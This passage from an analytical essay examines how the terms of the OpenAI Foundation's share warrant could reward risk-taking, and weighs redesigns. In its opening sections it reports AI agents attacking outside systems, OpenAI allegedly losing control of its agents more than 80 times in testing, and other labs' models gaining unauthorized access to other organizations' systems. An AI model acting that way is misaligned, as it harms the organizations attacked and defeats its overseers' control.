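OpenAI paused training while it was preparing to list its shares and seeking tens of billions of dollars from investors. If growth mattered above everything else, the company had good reason to keep training, or at least not to disclose the pauses.

The August pause also went further than the law clearly required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for it to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI left this promise out of the narrower framework it published in May 2026 to comply with state law, and the legal penalties apply to breaches of the narrower one. Keeping the older promise therefore counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. The promise also shows that the company had planned for such a pause before the warrant existed.

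How much this restraint counts against a strong growth incentive depends on what else was pushing OpenAI to pause. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the desire for growth dominates OpenAI's decisions. If a growth-driven OpenAI would have paused 20% of the time and a more cautious one 60%, the pauses should lower that estimate to 25%. But after a public attack by OpenAI's own agents, even a growth-driven company would probably have paused. If the chance of pausing was 80% for a growth-driven OpenAI and 90% for a more cautious one, the estimate would fall only to 47%.

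The higher figures seem more accurate. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The investigation began too late to cause the August pause, but OpenAI could have anticipated it. Customers and investors had also read about the attack. Another attack shortly before a listing might have hurt the share price more than a few weeks without training. If so, pausing was also the best way to protect shareholders.

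The pauses therefore don't show that the warrant is a weak incentive, because even a Foundation that badly wanted the warrant to pay off could have accepted a delay of a few weeks. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, but OpenAI could still release it later or move on to a better model.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack suggests the opposite. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of its tests in late June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company kept running similar tests into July. In November California sued over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more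 than 80 times during testing.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, but reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Neither company is known to be controlled by a charity with a warrant like the Foundation's. Competition, ordinary shareholders and poor monitoring could therefore explain OpenAI's haste without the warrant.

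The lawsuit does give the Foundation a new financial reason to be careful, because California has sued the Foundation as well as the company. If a court held the Foundation responsible for its own failures of oversight, the Foundation could owe money directly and might have to sell shares to pay. The earlier example of an accident excluded this risk by assuming that limited liability capped the Foundation's losses at the value of its investment in the company.

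### Which way the influence runs

OpenAI says that sharing directors helps to "avoid fragmented governance". On this reading, people who have a duty to the mission are present when the company plans its budgets and products, and they can object before it has spent the money. A separate board of outsiders would learn about most decisions late, from people with a reason to reassure it. It might then have to choose between accepting a decision and dismissing the directors who made it.

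Critics think the overlap between the two boards is more likely to make the charity serve the company's interests than the reverse. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest. Transformer wrote at the time of the recapitalization that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Nine of the eleven people who would vote on dismissing the company's directors are themselves directors of the company. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and dismiss those directors would mean almost nothing if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company.

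The 2026 appointments support both readings. Two bank chief executives, an obvious choice for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, joined both the company's board and the Foundation's. Christiano suits a charity worried about AI safety, but he has no vote at the company. The critics' reading fits the boards slightly better, because every voting member of the company's board also votes at the Foundation, while the two people whose only duty is to the Foundation can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

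The warrant would have little effect if either reading were completely right. Directors who put the mission first would ignore it in safety decisions, as the agreements require. Directors who mainly served the company would favour growth for its ordinary shareholders even if the Foundation had no warrant. The warrant would matter most to directors who take their duty to the charity seriously but measure its success by how much money it can give away. They could approve a risky strategy for unselfish reasons, and the mission-only rule wouldn't stop them if they regarded it as a business decision rather than a safety decision.

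## Which undisclosed terms would change the answer

A director who wants the Foundation to have as much money as possible to give away would need to read the warrant contract to know which decisions help. Some possible terms would reward an early surge in the share price, others would reward a gamble in the warrant's last week, and a few would remove most of the incentive to take risks.

A similar contract from the same month is public. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) gives OpenAI the right to buy 160 million shares in the chipmaker as an incentive to buy its chips. The Foundation's contract may differ, since AMD's warrant was part of a commercial deal between two companies, but AMD's warrant shows how lawyers usually handle these terms.

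The examples below use the earlier assumptions. The company has 100 shares that start at $1 each, the Foundation owns 26 of them, and the hurdle is $10. The warrant gives the Foundation either 7 free shares or an ordinary call option on 10 shares, about what the tax filing implies at 60% volatility. Each $1 of share price represents $500 billion of company value.

### The test date

A share-price hurdle that can be met on any day is much easier to clear than one tested only in October 2040. With 60% volatility and expected growth of 15% a year, a share that starts at $1 has about a 26% chance of reaching $10 at some point in fifteen years, but only a 12% chance of being above $10 at the end.

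If the warrant grants free shares and the share price can meet the target on any day, the Foundation could gain from a peak that doesn't last. Suppose a boom in AI shares lifts the price to $9.50 in 2031, and releasing a new model would take it just past the $10 target for a month. Releasing the model on time would make the Foundation about $240 billion richer that day, after dilution. If OpenAI delayed the release by six months for safety work, it would miss the boom and the Foundation would not get the free shares. If the price were tested only once, in 2040, the same delay would barely affect the warrant.

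An any-day test also has a safety advantage. Once the Foundation has received its free shares, it owns only ordinary shares, and the warrant no longer gives it a reason to gamble. With a single test, that reason lasts until 2040.

The date matters less for an ordinary call, because exercising early normally gains the holder nothing if the share pays no dividends. But this assumes the holder can sell or hedge the option instead. If the Foundation can do neither, and the contract allows early exercise, it might exercise at a peak in the share price and sell the shares to secure money for its grants.

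### How the contract measures the price

AMD's contract uses the average price over the five trading days before exercise. If the shares don't trade anywhere, AMD's board and OpenAI jointly choose an independent appraiser.

Averaging makes the price much harder to manipulate. Suppose the target is $10 and the share price has been steady at $9.80. If the contract uses one closing price, a rise of 20 cents on one day is enough. To meet the target on a five-day average with a single day's trading, the price would have to reach $10.80 that day. With a one-year average, it would have to reach about $60.

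A one-year average would also make last-day bets almost pointless, since a $3 gain on the final day would raise the average by about a cent. Averaging would have cost the Foundation little at the outset, because it reduces the value of an ordinary call by about 6% at 60% volatility.

A private funding round would give the company the most influence, because the company negotiates the price and picks the date. Suppose an ordinary share is worth $9.70. A new investor might pay $10.20 for a share that includes a right, worth 50 cents, to be repaid first if someone buys the company. If the contract used that headline price, the hurdle would be cleared even though an ordinary share was still below it. OpenAI already uses such prices to describe the Foundation's wealth. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion, based on the valuation in a new round.

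Prices from trades between private investors are harder to control but not always reliable. AI companies' share of trading on the Forge Global marketplace rose from about 2% in 2022 to 44% in 2025, yet National Law Review warns that prices in such thin markets can differ materially from what a company is worth.

OpenAI will probably have a public share price well before 2040. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that OpenAI would have to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts promoting the shares to investors. The warrant's terms may become public then. But OpenAI is in no hurry to go public. It said in a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company".

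### A sudden grant and a gradual one

The table shows the Foundation's total wealth on the test date, after dilution from the warrant.

| Share price before the grant | No warrant | 7 free shares at the hurdle | Ordinary call on 10 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.90 | $1.29 trillion | $1.29 trillion | $1.29 trillion |
| $10.10 | $1.31 trillion | $1.56 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| $12 | $1.56 trillion | $1.85 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
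| $20 | $2.60 trillion | $3.08 trillion | $2.94 trillion |
| $40 | $5.20 trillion | $6.17 trillion | $6.21 trillion |

The two warrants are worth almost the same at a share price of $40, but they differ greatly near the hurdle. When the price rises from $9.90 to $10.10, the Foundation gains about $270 billion if the warrant grants free shares and about $30 billion if it is an ordinary call.

The exercise price determines how much the warrant's payoff jumps when the share price reaches the hurdle. If a warrant covers N shares, with a hurdle of H and an exercise price of K, the payoff jumps from zero to N × (H − K), before dilution. Free shares have a K of zero, so the holder gains their full value at once. An ordinary call has K equal to H, so there is no jump and the payoff grows as the share price rises above the hurdle. With a $10 hurdle, an exercise price of $5 would make the jump per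 share half as large as it would be for free shares.

OpenAI's phrase "the right to buy shares at a set price" doesn't rule out a sudden grant. AMD's warrant also gives OpenAI the right to buy shares at a set price, but that price is one cent a share, and OpenAI can exercise the warrant only after meeting separate conditions. The shares are then practically free.

AMD's contract also contains the formula for net exercise, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI used the same method for the Foundation. But with an exercise price of one cent, the number of shares issued hardly changes as the share price rises. OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price exceeds a set price. That fits either an exercise price equal to the set price or a schedule that grants extra shares at higher share prices.

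Such a schedule could have several small jumps. If the Foundation received one free share at $10 and the other six at higher prices, the jump at $10 would be about $37 billion instead of $240 billion. The company might then gamble to reach several different prices, but the payoff from each gamble would be much smaller.

In the years before the test, a gradual grant, which works like an ordinary call, rewards extra volatility more than a sudden grant of free shares with the same starting value, because the call gains most from prices far above the hurdle. At 60% volatility, the Foundation would accept a 3.7% lower share price for ten more percentage points of volatility if it held the call, compared with 2.2% if it held the right to free shares. Near the test, however, the sudden grant is more dangerous.

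A larger warrant strengthens both incentives. Doubling the number of free shares raises that 2.2% only to about 3.6%, because the larger warrant also loses more value when the share price falls.

### Dilution, splits and dividends

The contract almost certainly adjusts for share splits. Otherwise, the company could merge every five shares into one, which would raise November's price from about 2.1 times the starting level to about 10.5 times and clear the hurdle without making shareholders any richer. AMD's contract adjusts both the number of shares and the exercise price to prevent this.

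AMD's warrant also protects OpenAI against dividends. If AMD paid a $1 dividend when its share price was $10, the warrant would cover about 11% more shares. The exercise price would stay at one cent, the lowest the contract allows, but a similar term in the Foundation's warrant could lower a much higher exercise price, such as $10. Without such protection, the Foundation would have a reason to prefer that OpenAI Group reinvest its profits, since each dividend would make the hurdle harder to reach. That would favour faster growth, and more risk if the company ran out of safe investments.

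The adjustments in AMD's warrant don't cover ordinary sales of new shares. If the Foundation's warrant is similar, it covers a fixed number of shares, which become a smaller percentage of the company as it issues more. If the warrant covered 7 shares for every 100 outstanding at the recapitalization, it would cover fewer than 5 for every 100 once the share count had grown by half.

A warrant for a fixed percentage would avoid this but would reward the Foundation when the company got bigger. If the company sold 10% more shares at a fair price, its value would rise by 10%. The value of a fixed percentage of it would also rise by 10%, at the expense of the other shareholders. The Foundation would therefore gain whenever the company sold shares to buy more computing power, even if the investment earned no more than it cost.

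### Mergers and a stock market listing

In a merger, the contract could cancel the warrant, test the hurdle at the sale price, or replace the warrant with something of equal value. Suppose a buyer offers $8 a share in 2034, when the warrant has six years left. At 40% volatility, the right to 7 free shares is worth about $200 billion. If the contract cancels the warrant, the Foundation receives $1.04 trillion for its ordinary shares. It would need an offer of about $9.50 a share to make up for the lost warrant. If the contract tests the hurdle at the sale price, the Foundation should hold out for just over $10.

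A term cancelling the warrant in a merger would discourage the Foundation from agreeing to one, even though the mission might require it if the buyer were a more careful AI company. A fair cash payment or a warrant of equal value on the buyer's shares would remove that obstacle. The Foundation probably wouldn't control the buyer, so it couldn't make that company take more risk.

AMD promises not to use a merger to avoid its obligations under its warrant. The Foundation is better protected because it can veto a sale of OpenAI Group. Before consenting to a change of control, it must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice, and the state can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense.

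A listing would matter mainly for how the share price is measured, unless the contract also tests the price at that point. In that case, the Foundation would have a reason to delay the listing until the share price had risen almost fivefold from November's level. Not For Private Gain, which is more concerned with control, has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. If they didn't, both the warrant and the Foundation's concern for safety would have less influence on the company.

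### The right to sell the warrant

If the Foundation can sell the warrant, it can exchange an uncertain payment in 2040 for grant money at any time. After a sale, it would have no stake in whether the share price cleared the hurdle. Until then, it would still gain from higher volatility.

AMD's contract requires AMD's consent for most transfers outside OpenAI's own group. A similar term in the Foundation's warrant would let OpenAI Group decide whether the Foundation could sell, although the Foundation appoints the directors who would give consent. The Foundation might also have to sell at a discount. At 25% off the $26.8 billion in the tax filing, it would give up $6.7 billion.

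If the Foundation can't sell or hedge the warrant, then until the test it keeps both its interest in the company's survival and its incentive to favor risk.

### Designs that would reward risk less

Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to appoint an independent chief executive for the Foundation, with expertise in both philanthropy and overseeing the company, and to disclose the resources it gives the safety committee. These changes would cost little compared with the sums at stake and might make the Foundation more willing to resist the company, but they would leave the warrant's payoff unchanged. The redesigns below would change the payoff or who receives it. They are illustrations, and nobody is known to have proposed them for OpenAI.

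The hurdle could move with the stock market. For example, it could be $10 if the market tripled by 2040 and $33 if the market rose tenfold. The Foundation would then no longer be paid for a boom that lifted every company, the kind of luck that changed the value of some option grants in Shue and Townsend's study.

An index hurdle would do little to discourage risk. The warrant would still gain value from swings in OpenAI's share price relative to the market. If OpenAI's volatility is 60%, the market's is 16% and the correlation between them is 0.5, the volatility of the relative price is about 54%. An index of AI companies would be worse for safety, since helping a rival would raise the hurdle. An index hurdle would also reduce the Foundation's payout when it might need the money most. If AI made the whole market rise tenfold, OpenAI's share price could reach $30 and the warrant would still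 pay nothing.

Starting the grant at a lower price would work better. The Foundation could hold an ordinary call on about 7 shares with an exercise price of $3, which would have been worth the same $26.8 billion at 60% volatility. It would then accept a fall in the share price of up to about 1.9%, instead of 3.7%, in exchange for ten more points of volatility. Brisley's proposal to release executives' options gradually as the share price rises follows a similar principle.

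At a share price of $40, this call would still bring the Foundation about 6.6 shares, compared with 7.2 from the equally valuable call at $10. Other shareholders would be worse off in moderately good outcomes. At a share price of $6, they would have to give the Foundation about 3.6 shares, compared with none under the original warrant.

A cap on gains could further reduce the incentive to gamble, as Flor, Frimor and Munk found for executives. In the earlier choice between a certain price of $6 and a one-in-ten chance of $40, an ordinary call on 10 shares barely makes the gamble worthwhile before dilution. If the call stopped gaining value above $20, the certain $6 would be clearly better. But the Foundation would receive $1 trillion less whenever the price reached $40, so the cap would give up much of the public's share of the largest gains.

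A safety condition would cancel the warrant after a serious incident. Suppose a bold strategy raises the chance of clearing the hurdle from 7% to 10%, but also raises the chance of an incident from 5% to 40%. If every incident cancels the warrant, and incidents don't otherwise affect the price, the bold strategy lowers the chance of payment from 6.65% to 6%. If investigators discover only half of the incidents, the bold strategy raises the chance of payment from about 6.8% to 8%.

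The condition would therefore need a judge with good access to the company and no stake in the result. The Foundation's safety committee would be a poor choice, because the Foundation would lose its warrant if the committee found a serious incident. Cancellation would also benefit the other shareholders, who would avoid dilution after a failure they might have encouraged. Giving the forfeited shares to another charity would remove that benefit.

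Giving the whole warrant to an independent charity would be the simplest way to separate control from this reward. The charity would have no power over the company before the test, since a warrant normally carries no votes, and the public would keep the same share of the gains. The Foundation would lose an asset apparently valued at $26.8 billion in its tax filing, and someone would have to choose trustees who didn't answer to OpenAI. Some incentive might remain, because a Foundation that cares about all charitable spending would still be pleased to see another charity become rich. But it couldn't use the money to expand its own programmes, which is probably the stronger temptation.

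The table compares these terms and designs, assuming the rest of the contract stays the same unless stated otherwise.

| Term | Effect on risk | Effect on speed | Effect on late gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test at year 15 | Rewards risk for the whole term | Small unless early leads last | Strong near the hurdle if the shares are free |
| Hurdle that counts on any day, with free shares | Rewards risk until the price clears the hurdle | Rewards an early peak | None once the hurdle is cleared |
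| One closing price or funding round | Little change | Rewards well-timed good news | Stronger |
| One-year average price | Slightly weaker | Little change | Much weaker |
| More shares | Stronger | Slightly stronger | Stronger |
| All shares at the hurdle, same starting value | Weaker in the early years | Little change | Much stronger |
| Gradual grant above the hurdle, same starting value | Stronger in the early years | Little change | Much weaker |
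| Lower exercise price, same hurdle and starting value | Weaker in the early years | Little change | Stronger |
| No protection against dividends | May be stronger | Favours reinvestment | Little change |
| Fixed percentage of the company | Little change | Rewards raising money to expand | Little change |
| Cancellation in a merger | Discourages a safe sale | Discourages joining a rival | Little change |
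| Right to sell the warrant | Stronger before a sale, none after | Favours good news before a sale | None after a sale |
| Hurdle tied to a market index | Slightly weaker | Stronger if the index covers AI rivals | Little change |
| Ordinary call starting at $3, same starting value | About half as strong | Little change | Weaker near $10 |
| Limit on gains above $20 | Weaker for very large gambles | Weaker once gains reach the limit | Little change near $10 |
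| Safety condition | Weaker if investigators find most incidents | Weaker | Weaker, but encourages concealment |
| Independent charity holds the warrant | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
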